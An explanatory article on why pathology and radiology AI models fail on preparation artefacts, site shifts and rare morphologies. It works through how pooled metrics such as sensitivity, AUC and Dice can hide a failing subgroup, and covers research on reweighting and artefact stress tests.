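# Preparation artefacts, site shifts and rare morphologies in pathology and radiology models, and why averages hide them

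## How the images are made and how the models are scored

Pathology is the study of disease in tissue, and radiology is the study of disease through images of the inside of the body. Both fields now use machine-learning models that take an image and return a diagnosis, a tumour grade, a probability of disease or the outline of a lesion. These models can score very well on average and still fail on certain slides, at certain hospitals or on certain diseases. Some failures come from preparation artefacts, which are defects introduced when a laboratory cuts, mounts, stains or scans the tissue, such as a fold, a blurred patch or a stray fragment from another patient. Others come from site shifts, which are systematic differences between one hospital's images and another's, or from rare morphologies, which are uncommon appearances of tissue or disease with few or no examples in the training data.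 Telling these causes apart requires knowing how the images are made.

### From biopsy to whole-slide image

Tissue starts to decay as soon as it loses its blood supply. *Decoding (digital) histopathology* (Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure for turning it into a digital image. People still carry out this procedure largely by hand, and every step has a typical defect. The first defects arise during the operation, when hot instruments burn the edge of the sample or forceps crush it.

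The sample is then fixed in a formaldehyde solution, which links its proteins together and stops the decay. Too little fixation distorts the cells, and too much can affect later staining. Fixation time varies even within one hospital. *Evaluating AI-Based Mitosis Detection for Breast Carcinoma in Digital Pathology* reports that at Bicêtre Hospital in France, biopsies spend at least 6 hours in fixative and surgical specimens spend 24 to 48 hours. The hospital also scans the two kinds of specimen with different scanner models, so an image's appearance could reveal which kind it shows.

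Technicians next embed the tissue. They draw out the water with increasingly strong alcohol, remove the alcohol with xylene and soak the tissue in paraffin wax at 56 to 58 °C (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Stain Normalization of Histopathological Images Based on Deep Learning*). The hardened block holds the tissue in one orientation, so a structure that lies at the wrong angle may never appear in the image.

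A slicing machine called a microtome cuts the block into sections, usually 2 to 5 µm thick depending on the laboratory. Thickness alone can change how a section looks considerably. Shah, Polónia and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features*, cut thyroid tissue from 16 surgical specimens at eight thicknesses between 0.5 and 10 µm, using the same technician, microtome, staining batch and scanner throughout. Thicker sections were darker and blurrier, with prominent tears at 6 and 10 µm. Even between 2 and 3 µm, both ordinary settings, the average brightness of the cell nuclei differed significantly. Sections can also fold as they settle on the glass.

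An unstained section is almost transparent, so laboratories routinely stain it with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Haematoxylin turns nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns the rest of the cell and the surrounding material pink. Protocols vary widely. The one in *Investigating the Immune Effects of Radiotherapy in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* uses 3 minutes in haematoxylin and 45 seconds in eosin, while the one in *Ly6G+ granulocytes-derived IL-17 limits protective host responses and promotes tuberculosis pathogenesis* uses 5 to 10 minutes in each. To examine the variation in routine work, Khan, Härkönen and colleagues (2026), in *Staining normalization in histopathology*, sent sections from the same skin, kidney and colon blocks to 66 laboratories in 11 countries and held the other factors constant. The stained sections differed drastically in colour.

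A technician then glues a thin cover over the tissue, sometimes trapping air bubbles, and a scanner photographs the slide in squares or lines that software stitches into a single digital scan, called a whole-slide image. Scanners add variation in focus, seams and colour. At "40×", one scanner may record 0.25 µm of tissue per pixel and another 0.5 µm. Xu and colleagues show the same set of slides looking pink from one manufacturer's scanner and purple from another's.

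Most of these defects are just a nuisance to a pathologist, but a model has only the image file to work from. Kanwal, Khoraminia and colleagues (2024), in *Equipping computational pathology systems with artifact processing pipelines*, note that pathologists usually ignore damaged areas, and if a defect does get in the way they can often order a fresh section from the block.

### Radiographs, CT scans and maps of gene activity

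A radiograph is a single X-ray projection of the body. For computed tomography (CT), a scanner takes projections from many angles and an algorithm reconstructs cross-sections from them. According to *RadEdit* (2023), resolution, contrast, the patient's position and markings on the image vary with the equipment and protocol. In CT, the operator can also lower the radiation dose, but this makes the image noisier. *Performance of a Deep Learning Reconstruction Method on Clinical Chest–Abdomen–Pelvis Scans* gives the usual range of tube voltage as 80 to 140 kV, with dose rising roughly as the square of the voltage, so 80 kV delivers about a third of the dose of 140 kV. Reconstruction after the scan involves further choices. In *Impact of CT acquisition settings on the stability of radiomic features*, raw data from one scanner yielded nine sets of images that differed in slice thickness, pixel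 grid and kernel, the filter that sets the balance between sharpness and noise.

Spatial transcriptomics measures which genes are active at each place in a tissue section. In some methods, the section lies on a surface covered with probes that capture RNA, the working copies of genes, and tag each molecule with its position for later sequencing. In others, a microscope counts labelled RNA molecules in place over several rounds of imaging. Both produce a table of counts, genes by positions, often with an H&E image of the same or a neighbouring section. The counts depend on how far the RNA had decayed before preservation, how much of it the chemistry released and how deeply the laboratory sequenced. Imaging in rounds can also introduce errors. *Quality control for single-cell analysis of high-plex tissue profiles using CyLinter*, which covers a related technique that maps proteins, documents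 unfocused areas, stitching errors and cells that moved or washed away between rounds, which then look negative for every later marker. Methods that image RNA in rounds are presumably prone to the same errors.

### From slide to prediction

Whole-slide images are too large for most models to process in one piece. Berman, Orchard and colleagues (2023) calculate in *SliDL* that a piece of tissue 20 mm square, scanned at 40×, gives an image 80,000 pixels on each side, or 19.2 GB uncompressed. Software therefore cuts the slide into small square tiles, which are 224, 256 or 512 pixels wide for the 19 models in *From Patches to Patients* (2026). At 256 pixels, Berman's example gives nearly 98,000 tiles, each 64 µm across, before the software discards those that show bare glass.

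A foundation model converts each tile into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the tile. Foundation models are large image models trained without task labels, for instance to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture. *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 of them, which produce between 512 and 2,560 numbers per tile. One of the 14 was trained on 3.1 million slides. Researchers usually leave the foundation model unchanged and train only a small network, the aggregator, which combines all the tile embeddings of a slide into one prediction.

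The aggregator has to cope with a label that belongs to the slide as a whole. "Cancer" may be true of fifty tiles in ten thousand, and nobody has marked which fifty. The standard solution comes from Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, who replaced the plain average of the embeddings with a weighted one:

$$z = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k h_k, \qquad a_k = \frac{\exp(s_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(s_j)}, \qquad s_k = w^\top \tanh(V h_k)$$

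Here $h_k$ is the embedding of tile $k$, $s_k$ is a score that the network computes from it, and $w$ and $V$ are learned in training. The weights $a_k$ are positive and sum to 1. A final classifier turns the slide's representation $z$ into a probability. The same paper refines this method with gated attention, which multiplies the tanh term by a second learned factor between 0 and 1. *Seeing Beyond the Lesion* (2026) still describes gated attention as a standard choice that performs about as well as newer designs.

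In a plain average, fifty tumour tiles among ten thousand contribute half a percent of $z$. With the weighting, if training has raised their scores by 6 above all the others, each counts about 400 times as much as a healthy tile, and together they make up two thirds of $z$. The weight depends only on the score, so fifty tiles of folded tissue with the same scores would also make up two thirds.

Ilse and colleagues hoped that the attention weights would also show doctors which tiles led to a diagnosis. *GCE-MIL* (2026) objects that training optimises the weights only for classification, so a high weight is weak evidence that a tile shows the disease.

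### Four kinds of distribution shift

Write $x$ for an image and $y$ for its label, and $p(x, y)$ for the probability of meeting that image with that label. Distribution shift means that $p(x, y)$ in the training data differs from $p(x, y)$ in use. The joint probability splits in two ways,

$$p(x, y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y),$$

and one can ask which factor has moved. Jahanifar, Raza and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology*, sort the shifts in pathology this way. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, do much the same for medical images in general, with one useful addition: they treat the image as an imperfect measurement of the real anatomy, which nobody observes directly.

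*Changed image appearance.* A hospital buys a new scanner, and its slide images come out purple. The tissue and its correct diagnosis are unchanged, but the distribution of images, $p(x)$, has changed.

*Changed disease frequency.* The disease frequency $p(y)$ changes, while diseased and healthy images each look as they did before. If half the training images show a cancer but only one in a hundred patients in a screening programme has it, the prior odds fall by a factor of 99. An image with a 0.9 probability of cancer in training then has a probability of about 0.08 in screening. If the new frequency is known, a simple reweighting corrects for the change.

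*Changed link between cue and label.* Pathologists often mark a suspicious area on the glass with a pen. Berman and colleagues warn that a model may learn to recognise the pen mark instead of the cancer. In the training data, the presence or absence of ink predicts whether the slide shows cancer. A fresh clinical slide has no ink on it whether or not it shows cancer, so the probability $p(y \mid c)$ of the label $y$ given the cue $c$ has changed. A feature that predicts the label in training without being a sign of the disease is called a shortcut.

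*A disease absent from training.* A chest-radiograph model from before 2020 has no label for COVID-19. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) classifies a new pandemic disease as a change in the images, because the patient population has changed. Jahanifar and colleagues treat unseen classes as a separate problem, in which the system has to recognise that none of its labels fits. Their division is more useful, because correcting the images cannot supply a missing label.

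The remedy depends on the type of shift, so *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) presents a method for distinguishing changes in frequency from changes in appearance in radiographs, mammograms and retinal photographs.

Artefacts and site shifts both change how images look, but artefacts are sporadic. A fold, for example, alters a few tiles on a few slides and can turn up anywhere. A site shift affects every image from a hospital, and it often comes with a change in disease frequency because hospitals treat different patients. Each hospital's equipment and habits also leave a set of traces in every image, called its site signature. If one hospital supplied most of the cancers in the training data, its signature can become a shortcut, as the pen mark did. The distinction between artefacts and site shifts is not sharp, because a laboratory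 that habitually cuts thick sections will have blur as part of its signature.

A rare morphology is real biology. If the disease had no training examples, it falls under the fourth case. If it is an odd variant of a familiar cancer, there may be no distribution shift. A variant that accounts for one cancer in a thousand, both in training and in the clinic, leaves $p(x, y)$ unchanged, so even a perfect shift detector would not flag it. The model can still fail on the variant because it had too few training examples. Cleaning the data is also risky, because a filter that removes odd-looking tiles may discard the ones that show the disease.

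### The standard scores

The ten slides below are invented. A model gives each slide two cancer scores between 0 and 1, one from an image made on scanner A and one from an image made on scanner B.

| Slide | Cancer | Score, scanner A | Score, scanner B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2 | yes | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 3 | yes | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 4 | yes | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 5 | no | 0.60 | 0.30 |
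| 6 | no | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 7 | no | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 8 | no | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 9 | no | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 10 | no | 0.05 | 0.02 |

AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Four cancer slides and six healthy slides make 24 pairs of one cancer slide and one healthy slide. On scanner A, the cancer slide scores higher in every pair except slides 4 and 5, so the AUC is 23/24, or 0.96. AUC depends only on the order of the scores and doesn't require a threshold.

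Classifying a slide as cancerous or healthy requires a threshold, here 0.5. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the model detects, which on scanner A is 3 of 4, or 75%. Specificity is the share of healthy slides that it correctly clears, which is 5 of 6, or 83%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two, 79%. Plain accuracy can be misleading when a disease is rare. If one patient in a hundred is ill, a model that calls everyone healthy has an accuracy of 99% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

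Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the slides with a score near 0.8, about 80% should turn out to be cancer. Ten slides are far too few to check that, but the averages allow a crude test. The mean score on scanner A is 0.40, and 4 slides in 10 do show cancer. (It is a weak test, since a model that gave every slide 0.40 would pass it.)

On scanner B every score is lower but the order is the same, so the AUC is still 0.96. The mean score has dropped to about 0.23, although 40% of the cases are still cancers, and sensitivity at the old threshold falls from 75% to 25%. Thiringer and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in real data when they scanned 384 breast-cancer slides on five scanners. AUC stayed largely similar across the scanners, but calibration shifted.

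## How an average can hide a failing group

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 cancers, 950 are of a common type and 50 are of a rare one. A model finds 98% of the common cancers (931) and 60% of the rare ones (30), so its overall sensitivity is 961 out of 1,000, or 0.961. A software update then reduces the number of rare cancers it finds to 10 (20%), but its overall sensitivity falls only to 0.941.

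The total hardly moves because a pooled score is the sum of the group scores, each multiplied by the group's share of the cases. If group $g$ has share $w_g$ and score $m_g$, the pooled score is

$$M = \sum_g w_g\, m_g .$$

When only one group changes, overall sensitivity changes by that group's share times its own change, here 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02. A fall of that size is easy to overlook because chance alone can move a sensitivity of 0.96 by about 0.012 in either direction with 1,000 cancers, and by about 0.027 with 200. A small gain elsewhere can also hide the loss. If the same update had raised sensitivity for common cancers from 0.98 to 1, overall sensitivity would have gone from 0.961 to 0.960.

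The identity also gives the range of group scores consistent with a given total. A sensitivity of 0.961 means 39 missed cancers, and all 39 could be of the rare type, so sensitivity for that type could be anywhere from 0.22 to 1. A model with the same overall sensitivity could miss every case of a type that makes up less than 3.9% of the cancers.

Other scores average in the same way. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, cite the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, and log loss, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Crude calibration measures hide more, because overpredictions and underpredictions cancel. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets* describes a model for blood clots in the deep veins, tested on 10,014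 patients in 12 studies. On average the model predicted 1.02 cases for every case that occurred, which looks excellent, but the 95% interval ran from 0.79 to 1.32. With 1,897 cases, chance would shift the ratio by only about 5% in either direction, so most of the interval's width presumably comes from differences between the studies.

### The same identity for AUC

AUC averages over pairs of slides, one with cancer and one healthy, instead of single slides. If all the cancers are compared with the same healthy slides, each cancer appears in the same number of pairs, so a type that makes up 5% of the cancers makes up 5% of the pairs. The identity then holds with AUCs in place of sensitivities. If the common cancers have an AUC of 0.98 and the rare 5% have an AUC of 0.70, the overall AUC is 0.966. If the rare cancers' AUC drops to 0.50, which is no better than chance, the overall AUC is still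 0.956.

Hospitals are different, because each one brings its own healthy slides. Some pairs then match a cancer from one hospital with a healthy slide from another. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give the general form:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \sum_{g,h} \omega_{gh}\,\mathrm{AUC}_{gh},$$

where $\mathrm{AUC}_{gh}$ compares positives from group $g$ with negatives from group $h$, and $\omega_{gh}$ is group $g$'s share of the positives times group $h$'s share of the negatives. Sudjianto and Liu illustrate it with six cases in two groups. The pooled AUC is 8/9, or 0.89, although the AUC inside one of the groups is 0.50. Five of the nine pairs cross between the groups, and the model happens to get all five right.

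As more hospitals are pooled, most pairs of cancer and healthy slides soon come from different hospitals. With five hospitals of equal size and equal disease frequency, only a fifth of the pairs come from within one hospital. A model can therefore get a good pooled AUC even if it can't detect cancer at any single hospital. For example, suppose two hospitals have the same number of slides, and 20% of the slides at the first and 80% at the second show cancer. A model scores every slide from the second hospital higher than any slide from the first, but its scores within each hospital are random. In 64% of all pairs, the cancer slide is from the second hospital and the healthy slide is from the first, and the model ranks all of these correctly. Another 32% of pairs lie within a hospital, where it ranks half correctly, and it ranks the remaining 4% wrongly. The pooled AUC is 0.80, although the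 AUC at each hospital is only 0.50. If the hospital with the higher scores had fewer cancers instead, the same model would have a pooled AUC of 0.20.

*Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) calls this an "AUC paradox" and reproduces it in simulations. Shifting one dataset's scores upwards inflated the combined AUC when that dataset also had more cancers, and deflated it when it had fewer. One remedy is to compute an AUC within each centre and average the results, weighting each centre by its share of the cases, as in *Developing Biomarker Combinations in Multicenter Studies via Direct Maximization and Penalization* (2019). This removes comparisons between patients from different centres, but a small centre still has little effect on the average.

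### Averaging per case, per class and per hospital

An average can also give each class the same weight, whatever its size. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) defines such a "macro" average as the unweighted mean of the class scores. Balanced accuracy is the familiar example, and people often choose it so that common cases don't outweigh rare ones, but this works only if the rare cases have their own label.

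To see this, add 9,000 healthy slides to the 1,000 cancers, and let the model correctly clear 95% of them.

| Average | Rare cancers found at 0.60 | Rare cancers found at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Per case (plain accuracy) | 0.951 | 0.949 |
| Per class, with the labels "cancer" and "healthy" (balanced accuracy) | 0.956 | 0.946 |
| Per group, with the rare cancers as a separate group | 0.843 | 0.710 |

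Balanced accuracy gives the cancers half the weight, but the rare type makes up only 5% of the cancers, so it gets 2.5% of the total weight. Labelling the rare type as its own class raises its weight to a third and makes the failure obvious.

Averaging AUCs by hospital instead of pooling all slides can change which model looks best. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) reports tests on stomach slides from five hospitals, each held out of training in turn. A standard attention-based aggregator had AUCs of 0.766, 0.845, 0.797, 0.811 and 0.880, which average 0.820. The hospital at 0.766 was one of the hardest for almost every method, although it supplied about 2,600 slides. Two other aggregators, CHIME-MIL and ACMIL, did not differ significantly in mean AUC across hospitals, yet ACMIL had the higher pooled AUC. This disagreement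 could arise because pooling gives large hospitals more weight or because it also compares slides from different hospitals.

*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a similar effect in intensive-care records. A method's gains were smaller when averaged over 76 hospitals than when calculated over all patients pooled together. For one of three models, the gain became a loss, though the loss was small enough to be due to chance.

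An average also depends on what counts as one case. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, note that 600 short segments of brain-wave recordings from 30 people count as only 30 independent units if the claim is about new people. Likewise, ten thousand tiles from one slide count as one patient. When a model outlines tumours, pooling pixels across patients gives large tumours most of the weight. The usual score for this task is Dice, which is twice the overlap between the model's outline and the reference outline, divided by the sum of their areas. As *MIRTO* (2026) shows for brain scans, pooled Dice is the average of the patients' Dice scores weighted by those summed areas. If one patient's outlines total 19,000 pixels with a Dice of 0.95, and another's total 1,000 pixels with a Dice of 0.20, the mean per patient is 0.58 and the pooled Dice is 0.91.

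Researchers do not always choose metrics with such differences in mind. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, looked at 138 image-analysis competitions held between 2018 and 2022 and found that the organisers of 24% of them had based their choice of metrics on common practice.

### The average patient fallacy

So far the average has only hidden a failure. Azhir, Murphy and Estiri (2025), in *The Average Patient Fallacy*, argue that averaging also causes failures, because models learn by minimising an average. Their argument has three steps:

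1. Training minimises the expected loss over all patients, so each kind of patient counts in proportion to its frequency.
2. Training adjusts a model by following the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to the model's parameters. If rare cases have share $w$, their contribution to the gradient is at most $w/(1-w)$ times that of the common cases. For a share of 1%, that is about one part in 99.
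3. The parameters therefore end up at $\theta_{\text{common}} + \varepsilon(w)$, the best setting for common cases plus a correction that vanishes as $w$ goes to zero.

They also argue that the objective itself is wrong, because in medicine a patient's importance does not depend on how common similar patients are. They open with a real 23-year-old patient whose lungs failed after a course of the antibiotic Bactrim. The hospital's early-warning system never raised an alert. Its developers had trained it largely on lung failure from sepsis, pneumonia and trauma. The case is striking but weak evidence for this argument, since the training data may have held no such patients, and no weighting scheme can help when there are no examples to weight.

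That training weights cases by frequency is true by definition. The training loss is itself a pooled score, and it obeys the identity above.

The claim about gradients is less reliable. Azhir and colleagues assert the bound without deriving it, and CLAI's *The Average Patient Fallacy* (2025), a plain-language version from their research group, goes further, saying that rare cases' gradients "are drowned out by prevalence." This holds only if a rare case and a common case have gradients of similar size, as they do at the start of training. With log loss, the gradient with respect to the model's raw output is the predicted probability minus the true label. If the model begins by giving every cancer a probability of 0.5, each case contributes 0.5, and a rare type with a 5% share contributes a nineteenth as much as the common type. But suppose training then raises the common cancers to 0.99 and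 leaves the rare ones at 0.10. A common case now contributes 0.01 and a rare one 0.90. After multiplying by their shares, the common cancers contribute 0.0095 and the rare ones 0.045, almost five times as much.

If the parameters have settled at a minimum by the end of training, the total gradient is zero, so the two groups' contributions to it must be equal in size and opposite in direction. For a rare group, the bound then fails unless both contributions are zero, as they would be if the model fitted both groups.

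Gradient descent can reduce error much more slowly on rare classes than on common ones. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) show this with a toy problem. After $t$ steps of size $\alpha$, the fraction of the original error left on a class is $(1-\alpha w)^t$, where $w$ is the class's share of the data. With $\alpha = 1$, a class with half the data has about a thousandth of its error left after 10 steps, while a class with a thousandth of the data still has 37% left after 1,000. They found the same pattern in image models when they added about 10,000 artificial classes, with five images each, to a set of handwritten digits. Plain gradient descent made almost no progress on the added classes. Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales each parameter's step, made progress on both common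 and rare classes.

Adam doesn't remove the delay entirely. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, used Adam to train a small network on four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. The network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, but not the rare ones until step 183. Developers often stop training when the average loss on held-out cases stops improving, and a rare group barely affects that average. A model stopped at step 100 would have looked much like the one Azhir and colleagues describe.

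Whether a fully trained model settles on the common pattern depends on how flexible it is. Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$ that must match $\mu_c$ for common patients and $\mu_r$ for rare ones. Minimising the average squared error gives

$$\theta = (1-w)\mu_c + w\mu_r = \mu_c + w(\mu_r - \mu_c),$$

which has exactly the form in the argument's last step. Now let the model recognise which kind of patient it has and use a separate number for each. The best values are $\mu_c$ and $\mu_r$, whatever the share $w$, as long as it isn't zero. Large networks are much closer to this second model.

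The exception is a rare cancer that looks the same as a harmless change in the embedding, because no aggregator, however flexible, can separate the two. If one in ten such slides is a cancer, the correct probability is 0.1, so frequency does decide the score. Giving the cancers a higher weight would catch more of them, but it would also raise more false alarms.

### Why a higher weight often changes little

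Giving a failing group more weight in training may not fix the failure, which suggests that low weight is not the main cause. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights changed the predictions early on, but after enough training most had no detectable effect. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% for runs that differed only in their random starting point. The first figure is steadier because it compares majority votes over nine runs. Removing examples of one class did change the predictions, and reweighting the remaining examples did not undo the change.

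Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved why this happens in some models. In a linear model, each training step adds multiples of the training images to the parameters. If there are more parameters than images, only one such combination from a given starting point fits every label exactly, and training reaches it however the images are weighted. They extended the result to very wide neural networks. The proof assumes that the model fits its training data perfectly, and regularisation strong enough to prevent that can let the weights affect the result. A different loss function can do the same. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) reports significant gains from weighting with a loss that falls off more slowly than the usual one.

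Pathology models often lie between these extremes, because researchers usually train only the aggregator. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analysed the simplest version, a linear classifier on fixed features. Weighting does work there, but the customary weight, the ratio of common to rare cases, is too small. Let $d$ be the number of features, $n$ the number of training cases and $\delta = d/n$. For idealised bell-shaped data and a squared loss, the weight that equalises the two classes' error rates is

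$$\rho = r + (r-1)\,\frac{\delta}{2w-\delta}, \qquad r = \frac{1-w}{w}.$$

With a rare share of 0.2 and one feature for every five cases, this gives 7 instead of the usual 4. The formula works only if $\delta < 2w$; otherwise no weight can equalise the errors. Multiplying both sides by $n/2$ turns the condition into $nw > d/2$, so the number of rare cases must exceed half the number of features. For an embedding of 1,024 numbers that means more than 512 rare cases, whether they are 5% of the training set or 20%. Real embeddings may behave as if they had fewer dimensions, which would lower this threshold, and an aggregator has more parameters than a linear classifier, which could raise it. Still, whether a weight can equalise the errors depends here on the number of rare cases, which a higher weight doesn't increase because it only counts the same patients more often.

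Studies of hospital records have found similar results. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, compared ordinary training with balanced sampling, separate models for each group and training aimed at the worst group, on five prediction tasks in three databases. The alternatives rarely beat ordinary training on all patients for any group, and the researchers concluded that improvement may need more or less noisy data. Their groups were defined by age, sex and ethnicity, and the smallest group in the largest database had 8,189 patients, so the result may not carry over to a tumour with 50 examples. In *ARMD-Predict* (2026), a study of antibiotic resistance, training for the worst group also failed to help at one hospital system, with a median AUC of 0.711 against 0.720.

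### What averages are good for

An average over many cases is more precise than a figure for a small group. In the opening example, the sensitivity of 0.961 over 1,000 cancers is uncertain by about 0.012 in either direction, but the 0.60 over 50 rare cancers is uncertain by about 0.14. Looking for the worst group adds another problem, because the lowest figure may be low only by chance. If a model's true sensitivity is 0.90 in each of 20 groups, and each group has 50 test cases, the lowest of the 20 measured sensitivities will be about 0.81 on average.

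An average is also useful because it reflects how many patients a model helps. Suppose a hospital can replace the original model, which finds 98% of common cancers and 60% of rare ones, with another that finds 94% and 80%. The replacement is clearly better for the worst group. But if 50 of every 1,000 cancers are rare, it finds 10 more rare cancers and misses 38 more common ones. A similar trade-off can occur in training. When Pfohl and colleagues trained for the best result in the worst age group, AUC fell and calibration worsened, particularly for younger patients.

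Azhir and colleagues accept much of this. They warn of a "reverse" fallacy, in which a model sacrifices common patients to rare ones, and they consider population averages appropriate for vaccination programmes, emergency triage and rationing in a pandemic. They propose scoring rare cases separately and weighting errors by clinical importance, while keeping performance on common cases above a fixed minimum. For the hospital, the replacement is worthwhile only if missing a rare cancer is at least 3.8 times as bad as missing a common one. They do not think an algorithm can set such weights, and want clinicians, patients, economists and ethicists to set them and record their reasons.

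## Folds, blur and stray tissue on the slide

In *GrandQC adaptation as an artificial intelligence tool for quantitative artifact detection*, Borrecho, Nina and colleagues (2026) ran an artefact detector on all 544 biopsy slides that a Portuguese laboratory scanned in one day. It flagged at least a few pixels as artefact on 97% of the slides. Half of the slides had artefacts on less than 1.5% of their tissue, but 12% of the slides had them on more than 10%.

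| Artefact | How it arises | What it does to a tile |
|---|---|---|
| Fold | The section doubles over during cutting, in the water bath or on the glass | Layers overlap, so the tissue looks thicker and cells lie on top of one another |
| Tear | Cutting or handling pulls the section apart | A gap replaces tissue, and the edges around it stretch |
| Air bubble | Air stays under the cover glass | The bubble's border crosses the tissue, and nearby areas lose focus |
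| Pen mark | Someone writes on the glass | Ink covers or tints the tissue |
| Dust or scratch | Dirt or damage on or under the cover glass | Dark spots appear, often semi-transparent |
| Thread | A fibre lands on the slide | A line crosses the tissue, with blur around it |
| Blur | The scanner focuses at the wrong depth | The outlines of nuclei and glands fade |
| Stray tissue | Dirty tools, shared processing fluid or an unclean water bath carry tissue over from another patient | Sharp, well-stained tissue appears that does not belong to the case |

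Some of these artefacts affect scanned images more than the view through a microscope. *Potential quality pitfalls of digitalized whole slide image of breast pathology* gives the example of small air bubbles, which pathologists usually accept because they leave the tissue's appearance unchanged. But the bubbles make the slide's surface uneven, so part of the scanned image is out of focus.

Blur, tears and opaque dirt mainly destroy information. If the scanner did not record a nucleus's outline, no later step can recover it from that image, although a new scan may. Stray tissue leaves the patient's own tissue intact but adds misleading information. Pen marks and folds can do both. Ink hides cells and can become the shortcut that Berman and colleagues warn about. In a fold shown in *GrandQC* (Weng, Seper and colleagues, 2024), a cell-counting model detected cells that were not there and labelled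 them as tumour.

### The 2021 stress test

*Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology* (Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues, 2021) reports an early systematic test of a convolutional network that sorted prostate tiles into tumour, benign glands and other benign tissue. The test used six datasets, each with 120,000 tiles that the network had classified correctly, 50,000 of them showing tumour. One dataset came from the network's training data, as a control, and three came from the same 51 slides, digitised on three different scanners. Software then added blur, dust, threads, greasy fingerprints, stray surface cells or stretching to every tile, or changed its brightness, contrast or stain.

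At the lightest of 16 levels of blur, the network missed 372 of 50,000 tumour tiles. At the next level it missed 2,476, or 5%. Pathologists would have tolerated both levels.

For the other artefacts, the researchers reported F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision (the share of tumour calls that are correct). F1 started at 1 by construction. Threads lowered it to 0.92, and stretching lowered it to between 0.96 and 0.98. Fingerprints lowered it to just under 0.98, roughly the same effect as rotating the tiles, which lowered it to about 0.976 in the worst case.

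Because the network classified every tile correctly before the artefact was added, each error can be attributed to the artefact. But the design can count only losses, since the sample contains no mistakes for an artefact to correct. The 5% is therefore an upper limit on the net loss of sensitivity at that level of blur. If the network ordinarily missed 2% of tumour tiles, a normal sample of 50,000 would include 1,000 missed tiles, and blur might push some of those back over the threshold. Those corrections could offset all of the 372 losses, but only some of the 2,476.

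The test also can't show how many patients would be affected, because the researchers put an artefact on every tile. A real slide may have artefacts on only a few tiles, and a tumour usually covers more than one. The researchers left out folds, which were too difficult to simulate. Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022) caution in *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* that simulated artefacts can't replace real ones in a test set, because they are based on simplified models of real variation.

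Artefacts caused errors mostly on tiles that were already difficult. The tumour tiles missed because of blur tended to contain a single gland or less, or a tumour that closely resembled benign tissue. Benign tiles wrongly classified as tumour often showed inflammation or precancerous changes. For several artefacts, the three datasets whose benign tiles came from right beside tumours had up to four times as many false positives as two of the others. A test set full of easy tiles would therefore understate the effect of artefacts.

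### Twelve foundation models under worst-case changes

Pathology models now mostly build on foundation models, which have had far more varied training. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, tested twelve of them, along with two older convolutional networks, on four collections of tiles. They left each model unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its embeddings. For each tile $x$ with label $y$, and each of eleven kinds of alteration $T$, software then searched for the settings $\phi$ that did the most harm within a limit $\epsilon$:

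$$\max_{d(\phi,\phi_0)\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(T(x;\phi)),\,y\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss of the classifier $f$, and $d(\phi,\phi_0)$ measures how far the settings are from those that leave the tile unchanged. The benchmark's index is the average AUC over the full range of the limit. It was about 0.8 to 1.0 for blur, rotation, cropping and zoom, 0.6 to 0.75 for stain changes, and 0.4 to 0.6 for noise, brightness and compression.

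An AUC of 0.4 is worse than guessing. Ordinary damage would usually push a model towards 0.5, but this search uses the correct label, so it can lower the scores of tumour tiles and raise those of healthy ones. The index therefore measures the worst case and doesn't predict how a model will do on a dusty slide. The ranking of the alterations may also partly reflect how much the search could adjust in each, since blur has little more than a radius to vary, while noise can change every pixel.

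The finding that blur was one of the mildest alterations is compatible with the 2021 test. If blur lowers all scores by a similar amount, as scanner B did in the ten-slide example, AUC stays the same while many tumour tiles drop below the threshold.

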